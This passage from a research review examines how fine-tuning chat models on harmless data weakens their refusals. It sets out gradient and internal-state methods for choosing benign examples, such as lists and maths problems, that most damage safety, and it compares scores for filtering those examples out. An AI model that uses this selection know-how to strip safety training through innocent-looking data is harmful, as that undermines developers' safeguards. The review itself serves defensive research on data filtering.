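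One ranking uses internal states, the vectors of activations that a model computes as it processes text. It measures the cosine similarity between each example's final internal state at the last token of the answer and the corresponding vector for each harmful example. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. He and colleagues expected examples with similar internal states to change the model in similar ways, but this isn't guaranteed, because an internal state shows how the model represents a text, not how training on that text would change the model.

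The other ranking uses gradients, which do describe that change. By the one-step rule from the first section, training on a harmless example makes a harmful answer more probable if their gradients have a positive dot product. He and colleagues simplified the LESS method by measuring gradients only in the starting model, but kept its correction for the bias towards short examples. They also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

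### Why the gradient ranking needed safe answers

If a ranking works, training on the lowest-ranked examples should do the least damage. The first version of the gradient ranking, which compared examples only with harmful answers, failed this test. The table shows harmful compliance after training on 100 examples from each end of the ranking.

| Pool | Reference answers | Highest-ranked 100 | Lowest-ranked 100 |
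| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

On Dolly, the harmful-only ranking was close to backwards. He and colleagues then paired the same ten requests with safe answers, averaged the gradients of each set, and scored each example z by

score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

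where g(z) is the example's gradient and the other two are the averages for the harmful and safe answers.

They attribute the earlier failure to unidentified confounding factors. One likely factor is that the harmful and safe answers respond to the same requests in the same language and chat format, so part of their gradients is unrelated to compliance. Training on an example that matches this shared part makes both kinds of answer more probable, and subtraction cancels out this effect.

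For example, suppose a step on example A lowers the loss on the harmful answers by 0.05 and the loss on the safe answers by 0.08. A step on example B lowers the loss on the harmful answers by 0.03 and raises the loss on the safe answers by 0.02. Ranking by the harmful answers alone puts A first. Ranking by both sets of answers puts B first, because the loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so A shifts the log-odds towards the safe answers by 0.03, while B shifts them towards the harmful answers by 0.05.

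Even the corrected ranking is coarse. The lowest-ranked Dolly examples led to 17.5% harmful compliance, compared with 8.2% for random ones, so the score found damaging examples in Dolly but not the safest ones. The ranking also depends on the reference set. In separate runs, the highest-ranked examples led to 54.8% harmful compliance when the reference set had ten harmful examples and 17.1% when it had five. With ten hate-speech requests as the reference set, the two ends of the ranking gave 40.2% and 11.1%.

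### Results for Alpaca and Dolly

In every run on 100 examples from these pools, He and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters for five passes in batches of 20, which makes 25 updates. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench set and had GPT-3.5 score the answers on a revised version of Qi and colleagues' scale. Harmful compliance is again the share of answers that scored 5, meaning they fully carried out the request. A cruder measure counts answers that contain no refusal phrase. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

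| Training data | Alpaca: harmful compliance | Alpaca: no refusal phrase | Dolly: harmful compliance | Dolly: no refusal phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% ± 5.0 | 14.4% |
| 100 selected by internal states | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 94.6% | 31.8% ± 6.0 | 46.1% |
| 100 selected by gradients | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 95.8% | 53.3% ± 17.4 | 74.4% |
| Whole dataset (different recipe) | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 43.6% | 44.8% ± 8.2 | 60.7% |

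Before fine-tuning, harmful compliance was 0%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%, slightly less than training on the harmless Alpaca examples selected by internal states did. The share of answers without a refusal phrase was almost the same for both (95.3% and 94.6%), so the difference comes from how highly GPT-3.5 scored the answers. GPT-3.5 may give higher scores to answers set out in neat steps.

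The fair comparison is between the runs on 100 examples, which had the same number of examples, passes and updates. But He and colleagues don't report the length of the answers in each subset, so the number of response tokens may have differed. The whole-dataset runs were trained differently, with a single pass in batches of 128, or roughly 400 updates for Alpaca, so their figures don't show that 100 selected examples do more damage than the 52,000 they came from.

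### The same examples in other models

He and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to select the Alpaca examples, then trained three other models on them.

| Model | Random | Selected by internal states | Selected by gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every model. The gap between the internal-state selection and the random baseline fell from 58 points in the original model to 43 in its larger version, 31 in Llama 3 and 15 in Google's Gemma, which was trained at a lower learning rate. The examples therefore seem to be damaging partly because of the text itself and partly because of something specific to the model that ranked them.

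The Dolly selections were tested on only one larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama. Its harmful compliance was 19.7% after training on random examples, 63.1% after the internal-state selection and 64.3% after the gradient selection. The internal-state selection had produced only 31.8% in the smaller model used to choose it, so the weaker result in that model wasn't simply because the chosen examples couldn't weaken refusal.

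### Equal maths scores, unequal refusal

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 problems at a time and tested it on 500 others. Because the answers are easy to check, they could measure what the model learned as well as how its refusals changed.

| Training data | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
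| None | 0% | 18.4% |
| Highest-ranked 100 by gradients | 53.4% ± 4.0 | 21.0% ± 2.0 |
| 100 random problems | 41.0% ± 17.5 | 21.0% ± 1.4 |
| Lowest-ranked 100 by gradients | 19.4% ± 16.0 | 19.2% ± 1.7 |

This is a more concrete example of Zeng and colleagues' theoretical argument that datasets with similar effects on a task can have different effects on refusal. All three subsets came from one narrow dataset, so a difference in subject can't explain much. The 34-point gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked problems is large compared with the spread between runs, but the 12-point gap between the highest-ranked and random problems is not.

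The maths scores are similar partly because the model learned very little from 100 problems. It answered about 92 of the 500 test questions correctly before training, 105 after training on the highest-ranked or random problems, and 96 after training on the lowest-ranked ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a subset that greatly improved the model's maths could also leave its refusals intact.

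Ranking by internal states gave the opposite order on GSM8K. Models fine-tuned on the highest-ranked problems complied with 18.3% of harmful requests, compared with 47.3% for the lowest-ranked. He et al. conclude that gradients rank examples more reliably across datasets, although they take more computation.

Random GSM8K problems did far more damage than random examples from Alpaca or Dolly. Fraser and colleagues note that Lyu and colleagues had also found that GSM8K weakened this model's safety. But the result may not carry over to newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them and found that GSM8K left refusal nearly intact in seven.

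### Lists and maths

He and colleagues found that many of the selected examples were lists or calculations. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by internal states were all lists. Of the 100 chosen by gradients, 45 asked for a list, and about half of the top answers in Dolly began as a list. With hate-speech requests as the reference, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were maths or unit-conversion questions.

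The paper doesn't report how common lists and maths are in each pool, so these counts don't show how over-represented either is among the selected examples. The mix selected also changed with the reference set. Instructions for illegal activities usually come in steps, so the ranking may have favoured lists partly because the reference answers were lists.

To test whether these formats matter, He and colleagues used keywords in the instructions to draw 100 random list examples and 100 random maths examples from Alpaca. Harmful compliance was 39.4% after training on the lists and 56.3% after training on the maths, compared with 13.0% for ordinary random examples. The internal-state selection had roughly the same composition as the random lists, but it raised harmful compliance 58 percentage points above the ordinary baseline, while the lists raised it 26. The ranking must therefore also have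 selected for something besides a request for a list.

In a further experiment, He et al. reformatted the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning. The instructions and almost all of the words stayed the same, but harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is good evidence that format alone can weaken refusal in this model. Comparing selected subsets can't show this, because examples that differ in format usually differ in topic too.

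But this experiment used rewritten examples, while a selector can only choose examples already in the pool, and few pools contain paragraphs of prose with a stray numeral in front. The experiment identifies a feature that could make the selected examples damaging, but it doesn't measure how much damage a selector could do by favouring that feature.

The rewritten answers also did more damage than the genuine lists. Several of the list examples that He and colleagues print are just words separated by commas, so the numeral at the start may matter more than the list.

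In the medical data from the previous section, by contrast, rewriting the answers as structured lists made the model safer. One possible explanation is that a language model wrote those lists, probably in a style close to Llama 3's own, while a numeral in front of ordinary prose is unlike what most chat models write. Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did little damage fits this explanation. If it is right, the danger depends on how far the training answers are from those the model would have given, rather than on the list format itself.

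### Do the examples share a direction with harmful data?

He and colleagues offer two conjectures about why some harmless examples weaken refusal. The first is that the gradients of these examples point in broadly the same direction as those of harmful examples. The average cosine similarity with the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K. For random examples it was −0.0395, with a standard deviation of 0.0032 over five samples. The signs fit the conjecture, but the differences in direction are small. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees, and −0.0395 to 92 degrees.

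Other results in the same paper count against the conjecture in this simple form. A negative cosine implies that a small step on random examples makes harmful answers less probable, yet training on them raised harmful compliance from 0% to 13.0%. GSM8K had a lower cosine than the lists but did about as much damage. And the harmful-only ranking, which measured similarity to harmful gradients, gave poor results.

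The conjecture works better as a claim about relative probability. Random examples might make harmful answers slightly less probable and refusals much less probable, which would still make compliance more likely relative to refusal. He and colleagues could test this by also reporting the cosines with the safe answers.

Another possibility is that the direction of training changes during the run. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in parameter space, and that training can start at right angles to them and then curve towards them. Under their assumptions, movement along these directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, so doubling the training time early in a run would multiply the damage by about 16. The theory could explain how data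 whose first gradients are harmless can still weaken refusal. But their measure of overlap with the sensitive directions didn't clearly separate gradient-selected Alpaca examples from harmless datasets, so the theory doesn't yet explain the effect of selecting examples by gradient.

### Do they displace the opening words of a refusal?

The second conjecture concerns the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that begins "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, and one that begins "1." usually continues as a list of steps.

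A small change at the start of an answer could therefore have a large effect. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time if its answer begins with "1." and 1% of the time otherwise. If 1% of its answers begin with "1.", it complies about 2% of the time. If fine-tuning raises that share to 70% and changes nothing else, it complies about 63% of the time.

Several findings fit this account. The ranking by He and colleagues was more informative when it used gradients from the first few tokens, and adding numerals to random answers greatly increased the damage. Nearly all the answers they print from their fine-tuned models begin with "1.". In a similar case from Cao and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 model trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples gives a numbered plan in response to a request about robbing a bank.

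Almost any harmless answer begins with something other than a refusal, so the conjecture also has to explain why lists weaken refusal more than ordinary prose does. The reason may be that lists all open the same way. If 100 answers begin with "1.", every update makes that opening more probable, whereas if they begin in 100 different ways, each update favours a different opening.

Maths is harder to explain this way, because GSM8K solutions begin in many different ways. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that a gradient-based filter also tended to flag arithmetic word problems. They suggest that examples with direct answers may reinforce a general pattern of immediate compliance, but they call the patterns in their flagged data suggestive rather than established.

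Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama 3.1 further to refuse, weakened its refusal by fine-tuning it on 100 random Alpaca examples, and then made every answer begin with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". With the phrase, harmful compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version trained on about 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on 256.

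This shows that the fine-tuned models could still complete a refusal once it had begun. It doesn't prove that losing the opening words caused the damage, because almost any language model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal. In the version with less refusal training, a third of the answers were still harmful after the apology, so losing the opening words can't fully explain the damage to that version.

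The two conjectures also overlap. He and colleagues measured gradients over the first ten tokens of each answer, so two examples may have similar gradients largely because their answers begin similarly. The success of the gradient ranking therefore doesn't show which conjecture is correct. Repeating the ranking with gradients from later in the answer would help distinguish them.

### Seeds and batch size

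The results vary a lot between runs. The 53.3% for Dolly examples selected by gradients has a standard deviation of 17.4 points over five seeds. The random baselines also vary with the examples drawn, since they average over five different draws of 100.

This noise is too small to explain the main Alpaca result. The 58-point gap between internal-state selection and the random baseline is nearly 15 times its standard error of about four points. The protective effect of low-ranked examples is less certain. On Alpaca they gave 3.8% harmful compliance, compared with 13.0% for random examples, but that gap is only a little over two standard errors and comes from five runs each. The evidence that low-ranked Dolly examples were worse than random ones is weaker still.

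He and colleagues always had the model choose the most probable next token, so an answer changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. If many refusals were close to changing after training, small differences between seeds could change many answers at once.

When He and colleagues trained on the highest-ranked GSM8K problems, batches of 10 or 20 did much more damage than batches of 50. They think this is because the ranking compares individual examples, and the gradient of a small batch stays closer to the gradients of the examples in it. But smaller batches also mean more updates. One pass over 100 examples takes ten updates in batches of 10, five in batches of 20 and two in batches of 50. Unless they adjusted the number of passes to compensate, the extra updates could explain some or all of the difference.

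Results for the lowest-ranked examples were especially sensitive to the training settings. In runs with a single pass over the data, reducing the batch size from 20 to 10 raised harmful compliance from 7.3% to 23.5% for the lowest-ranked examples and from 48.8% to 55.8% for the highest-ranked. A subset that looks safe under one set of training settings may therefore be unsafe under another.

### Tests on newer models

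Guo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples gave 76.2% harmful compliance, and training on the 100 whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data gave 52.7%. They conclude that gradient direction affects how severe the damage is, but that examples without harmful-looking gradients can still cause it.

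Their random baseline supports that conclusion. It is far above the 13.0% that He and colleagues found for Llama 2, although the two studies used different requests and judges. The result for low-ranked examples is less informative, because Guo and colleagues ranked examples only by similarity to harmful data. He and colleagues had already found that low-ranked examples do a lot of damage when ranked this way, but that low-ranked Alpaca examples do little when the ranking also uses safe answers as a reference.

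Springer and colleagues compared the effects of gradient-selected and random Alpaca examples on two small, newer models. They fine-tuned each model both fully and with LoRA, then had a judge score the answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 selected examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, full | 1.11 | 1.76 | 3.70 |
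| Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, full | 1.24 | 2.92 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | 1.24 | 2.68 | 3.15 |

The selected examples did more damage in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Llama with LoRA, where neither subset changed the score much. Guo and colleagues likewise found that training Llama 3.1 on 100 random Alpaca examples led to 75.4% harmful compliance with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. Their LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the gap isn't due to LoRA alone, but it shows that a subset's effect on refusal depends heavily on the training setup.

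## Scores that find the examples responsible for weaker refusal

If a small share of harmless examples causes most of the loss of refusal, a developer could score every example before training and leave out the worst. The gradient and similarity rankings of 2024 suggested this was possible, but they ranked some data in opposite orders, and the rankings changed with the choice of reference examples. Several groups have since proposed new scores. Most of these groups test a score by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the highest-ranked examples, another on the lowest-ranked and a third on random ones.

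### Two scores based on internal states

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, start from the observation that some layers of a model affect refusal more than others. Their method, LARF, has three steps:

1. Find the layer that affects refusal most. They used an uncensored model to write 110 harmless instructions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". They then strengthened or weakened one layer's weights at a time by 10% or 20% and counted refusals. The count changed most with the 13th layer in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and with the 18th in Qwen2.5.
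2. Build two reference points. They paired 100 harmful requests with answers that comply and with refusals, and averaged the internal states at that layer for each set.
3. Compare each training example's internal state r, at the last token of the answer, with both averages:

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

An example scores highly if the internal state it produces in the model is closer to that of complying with a harmful request than to that of refusing one. Comparing examples only with harmful answers worked less well, as it did for the 2024 gradient ranking. Li and colleagues suggest that models usually refuse in a few words, and that training on long, point-by-point answers disrupts this pattern.

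Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, blame a general rise in compliance. They found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3's internal states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but had moved in the direction associated with compliant answers. They score examples as follows:

1. Find the compliance direction. They take 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, average the internal states over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the average for refusals from the average for compliant answers. Researchers build persona vectors in much the same way.
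2. Choose the layer where the two kinds of answer are furthest apart along this direction, relative to the variation within each kind.
3. Measure how much further along the direction the training answer lies than the answer the model would have given:

score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the average internal state over an answer and v is the compliance direction, scaled to length one. The score includes the subtraction because training on a compliant answer changes the model little if the model would have answered that way anyway.

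Generating the model's own answers is slow, so in practice Zhang and colleagues subtract the internal state at the last token of the prompt instead. This weakens the rationale for the score, because a training answer identical to the model's own would score zero with the full formula but could score highly with the shortcut.

They justify the shortcut by reporting a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average score and GPT-4's rating of how compliant its answers are. But the datasets in that test included both acceptances and refusals, so the correlation only shows that the score can tell the two apart. It doesn't show that the score can rank harmless examples, since nearly all of those have compliant answers.

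The two scores have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so the LARF score equals

r̂ · (r̂_unsafe − r̂_safe)

where the hats mark scaled vectors. This also measures how far an example lies along a direction from refusal to compliance. The chosen layers nearly match too. DataShield uses layers 14, 14 and 19 for the same three models, which may even be the same layers numbered differently. The main differences are that LARF uses only the last token, while DataShield averages over the answer and subtracts a reference state.

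It would be natural to expect the two scores to pick many of the same examples, but neither paper reports the overlap.

 Two random picks of 1,000 from Alpaca's 52,000 examples would share about 19, so even a simple count would be informative.

### Training on the highest- and lowest-ranked thousand

Both groups fine-tuned models with LoRA for three passes over 1,000 examples and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows harmful compliance on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after training on Alpaca examples.

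| Score and model | Before fine-tuning | Random | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LARF, Llama 3 | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| LARF, Llama 3.1 | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| LARF, Qwen2.5 | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 0.5% |
| DataShield, Llama 3 | 3.5% | 18.5% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| DataShield, Llama 3.1 | 9.5% | 14.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| DataShield, Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 23.5% | 0.5% |

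Both scores, LARF and DataShield, separate damaging examples from safe ones in every model. The gap was even wider on Dolly. Llama 3.1 complied with 85.0% of the requests after training on the examples ranked highest by either score, and with 1.0% (LARF) or 1.5% (DataShield) after training on those ranked lowest.

Some of the published figures may be wrong. Both papers give starting rates of 3.5% and 9.5% for the two Llama models but assign them to opposite models, so one paper may have swapped the labels. The random baselines for Dolly also disagree. Li and colleagues report 39.3% for Llama 3 and 51.0% for Llama 3.1, while Zhang and colleagues report 20.0% and 13.0%. On HEx-PHI, another set of requests, Zhang and colleagues report a random baseline for each model that is identical on Alpaca and Dolly to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. These problems don't affect the gap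 between the highest- and lowest-ranked examples, but they make DataShield's advantage over random selection on Dolly hard to judge.

Fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples made every model safer than it was before, possibly because those examples include refusals. Both scores are designed to rank refusals near the bottom, and neither paper mentions removing them from the pool, which the 2024 study did. Neither group measured over-refusal in these models, so the safety gain may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

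### The size of the gradient

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use a score that makes no reference to harmful requests. For each example, they compute the gradient of the loss in the starting model and take its size:

Gᵢ = ‖∇ℓᵢ(θ₀)‖

A large gradient means that training on the example would change the model a lot. Bach and colleagues build on the idea that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pretrained state, because it learned from far more text in pretraining than in safety training. They propose that examples with large gradients are those on which safety training had changed the model's answers, so learning them reverses the change. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a related 2025 finding that statistical outliers in harmless data are unusually damaging.

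The size of an example's gradient alone doesn't show whether the example strengthens or weakens refusal. In the two-parameter example from the first section, the gradient (3, −1) made a refusal more probable and (−1, 1) made it less probable. Their sizes are 3.2 and 1.4, so a filter that removed the larger gradient would discard the example that strengthens refusal. The score can work only if large gradients in real data tend to make refusal less probable.

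To test this, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models separately on three subsets of Dolly, each containing 3,000 examples, or a fifth of the dataset: those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, and a random sample. They then measured compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random | Moderate gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
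| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

They also measured how far each model's predictions had moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Llama 3.1 was closer to its pretrained version than after training on those with moderate gradients (0.51 compared with 0.68) and further from its safety-trained version (0.14 compared with 0.06). This fits the proposed mechanism. But in Qwen2.5, training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model barely closer to its pretrained version than training on random examples did (0.14 compared with 0.15), although it weakened refusal more.

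Evidence about the gradients' direction is weaker. Among the final-layer parameters that safety training had changed most, larger gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained model, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 for the components that Bach and colleagues highlight. Other components of Llama's final layer showed no clear relationship. The researchers call this support preliminary.

They argue that the damage comes from the examples themselves and not just from large updates, because clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, helped little. In a longer experiment that trained Qwen2.5 on four tasks in turn, harmful compliance averaged 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.2% with the best clipping setting and 10.2% with moderate-gradient examples. However, the clipped model trained on all the data, while the moderate-gradient model trained on about a fifth of it. Training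 on a random fifth without clipping gave 31.1%.

Clipping is also a weak test with their optimiser, a version of Adam. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all of them by the same factor hardly changes the step. If every example in a subset has a large gradient, Adam also cancels much of the difference in size. The extra damage therefore probably comes from what the examples teach, which supports their conclusion.

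### Long answers or short ones?

The scores disagree sharply about which Dolly examples are dangerous.

| Group of Dolly examples | Average answer length in tokens | Damage to refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LARF, highest-ranked (Llama 3.1) | 269 | Most |
| LARF, lowest-ranked (Llama 3.1) | 19 | Least |
| Largest gradients (Qwen2.5) | 12 | Most |
| Smallest gradients (Qwen2.5) | 202 | Least |

DataShield's results agree with LARF's. Zhang and colleagues found that DataShield's highest-ranked Dolly examples had long answers and came mainly from brainstorming and open-ended questions, while its lowest-ranked examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. But Bach and colleagues found many of these "safe" types among the examples with the largest gradients, of which 28.6% were classification and 15.2% were questions about a supplied passage.

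Length probably explains part of each ranking. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, so ranking by gradient size tends to favour them. Wang and colleagues saw the same bias in their gradient score before they corrected for gradient size, and note that the short examples it favoured didn't always do more damage.

The LARF experiments have the opposite problem. The 1,000 highest-ranked Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1 had answers averaging 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 48 for the 1,000 lowest-ranked. Li and colleagues used the same number of examples and passes for both sets, so training on the highest-ranked set used about seven times as many response tokens. Training on a random subset with the same lengths as the highest-ranked examples would show how much of the damage comes from length, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues did this.

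However, the amount of text can't explain both sets of results. If more response tokens meant more damage, the examples with the smallest gradients would be the most harmful, since their answers were about 17 times as long as those in the examples with the largest gradients.

The judge, Llama Guard, might account for some of the conflict. A model trained on one-line answers may respond to a harmful request with a line too short to be dangerous, which Llama Guard might label safe. This could make the lowest-ranked examples in the LARF and DataShield experiments look safer than they are. But Bach and colleagues used the same judge, and their shortest answers did the most damage. The groups also used different harmful requests, numbers of examples and training settings. The most direct check would be to train the same model separately on each selection, with the same settings, and send both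 versions the same requests.

### Learning the selector

SEAL, which Shen, Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, learns a weight for each training example, so the developer doesn't have to choose a danger signal in advance. It learns the weights by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to fit the model to the weighted training data. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the fitted model has a low loss on a separate set of safe examples. The developer then removes the examples with the lowest weights.

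The one-step rule shows what this rewards. Suppose each example i has weight wᵢ and gradient gᵢ, and g_safe is the gradient on the safe set. After one training step, the loss on the safe set changes by about

−η Σ wᵢ (g_safe · gᵢ)

The selector lowers this loss most by giving more weight to examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the safe set's, so over one step SEAL amounts to gradient matching. Over a longer run, SEAL can also account for how the gradients change, but this requires training a model. Li and colleagues report that ranking Alpaca took six hours on eight processors with SEAL and half an hour on one with LARF.

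The results depend on what the safe set contains. Li and colleagues used a general instruction dataset of more than 100,000 examples as the safe set, and suggest that it contained damaging examples, which would train the selector to favour the wrong examples. Their comparison also can't show how well SEAL ranks examples. The harmful compliance figures for SEAL's highest- and lowest-ranked examples are identical in all 18 comparisons, which is very unlikely if they come from different subsets. Zhang and colleagues' tables contain nearly all of the same numbers.

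Behaviour-aware sampling is a method from October 2025 for choosing which safety examples to add to a harmless dataset. A small number may be enough, since Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusal after fine-tuning had weakened it. The right baseline is a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen safety examples, because this separates the benefit of choosing them well from the benefit of adding any at all.

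### What removal achieves, and what it costs

Training only on the most extreme examples makes a ranking look most useful. A developer is more likely to remove the worst fifth and train on the rest, which is a harder test of the ranking. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets and removed 2,000 from each sample, either at random or by LARF score. The table shows harmful compliance, judged here by GPT-4o, on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, first with random removal and then with LARF.

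| Training data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 28.0% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 10.3% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Medical questions | 29.3% → 28.8% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 25.8% → 20.5% |
| Maths | 18.8% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

Removal barely reduced task performance, since every task score stayed within one point of the random baseline. It also achieved little in about half of the cases. A difference of less than one point is only a few of the 400 requests, and the paper doesn't report how much LARF's results vary between runs.

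DataShield's results look stronger. After Zhang and colleagues used it to remove a fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1's harmful compliance on HarmBench was 14.5%, compared with 18.0% using LARF, 21.5% using SEAL and 47.5% without any removal. The filtered models all trained on the same number of examples, but the unfiltered model trained on 2,000 more, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test random removal to show how much that mattered. They also didn't measure task performance, so we don't know how filtering with DataShield affects it.

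Bach and colleagues measured it in their four-task experiment. They selected examples from each batch during training and averaged the results over all four stages and three seeds.

| Model | Harmful compliance: random | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients | Task score: random | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% | 58.9 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
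| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 46.8 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 55.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

Choosing examples with the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones made the models somewhat safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Task performance was still better than with random selection in two of the three models. The method made training take about 50% longer because it computes a separate gradient for each candidate example.

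Reddy and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of removal, using the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset. They used a small Qwen model to compute a compressed gradient for each example, compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers, and removed the fifth of the dataset whose gradients matched most closely. They then fine-tuned four models, each with three seeds, on the whole dataset and on several filtered versions. They list a single recipe of 2,297 updates, so removal doesn't seem to have shortened training.

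The table shows how often an attack got a harmful answer from the model. The attack adds to each request a string of characters optimised to make the model comply.

| Model | Whole dataset | Random fifth removed | Removed by the 2024 gradient ranking | Removed by the new score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
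| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Filtering by the new score beat random removal in every model, while filtering by the 2024 ranking gave a clear gain in only some of them. Task scores mostly stayed close to those of the randomly filtered models, and over-refusal didn't change consistently. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the 11 largest parts of the dataset, about the same length in most of the others and 11% longer in one, so length can't fully explain this ranking.

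Removing more data did not always work better. With Llama 3.2, the attack succeeded 30.3% of the time after Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of the data, but 39.0% of the time after they removed 40%, slightly more often than with no removal. The larger cut may take out too many of the examples that teach the model to refuse. Tulu 3 includes safety training data, and even the 20% filter removed about two-fifths of two of its safety subsets, including some curt refusals. Because of this safety data, the experiment isn't purely about benign data.

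Damage may also build up unevenly. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3 8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, and measured how far its parameters moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. At first the parameters moved quickly, but a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. If refusal drops sharply only after a certain amount of movement, removing the worst fifth of the data could prevent the drop in one run and make little difference in another.

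### Where the mechanisms conflict

LARF and DataShield assume that an example is dangerous if its answer resembles compliance with a harmful request. Bach and colleagues assume it is dangerous if the safety-trained model would have been unlikely to give that answer. Guo and colleagues consider the choice of examples less important. They argue that the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it is fragile, and that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts this link even when no example's gradient conflicts with safety.

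Existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did little damage favours the second account, since those are the answers it was most likely to give. The full DataShield formula would predict this result, but LARF would not, because it doesn't take into account what the model would have said. The success of LARF and DataShield with long, open-ended answers suggests that gradient size is not a complete explanation.

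Two kinds of example would help distinguish between these accounts. A long list of tips that closely matches what the model would have written itself has a small gradient but a high LARF score, while an unexpectedly short answer, such as "False", has a large gradient but a low LARF score. To control for length, an experimenter would need several answers of similar length to each instruction, and could then select four groups that combine a high or low LARF score with a large or small gradient.

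The experimenter should give all four groups the same instructions and number of updates, use several seeds, and include a random group for comparison. If harmful compliance varies with the LARF score regardless of gradient size, resemblance to compliance is the better explanation. If it varies with gradient size regardless of the LARF score, the case for a return towards the pretrained model is stronger. Similar damage in all the groups would support Guo and colleagues' view. The experimenter should also measure over-refusal in every group.

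## Five ordinary datasets under one training recipe

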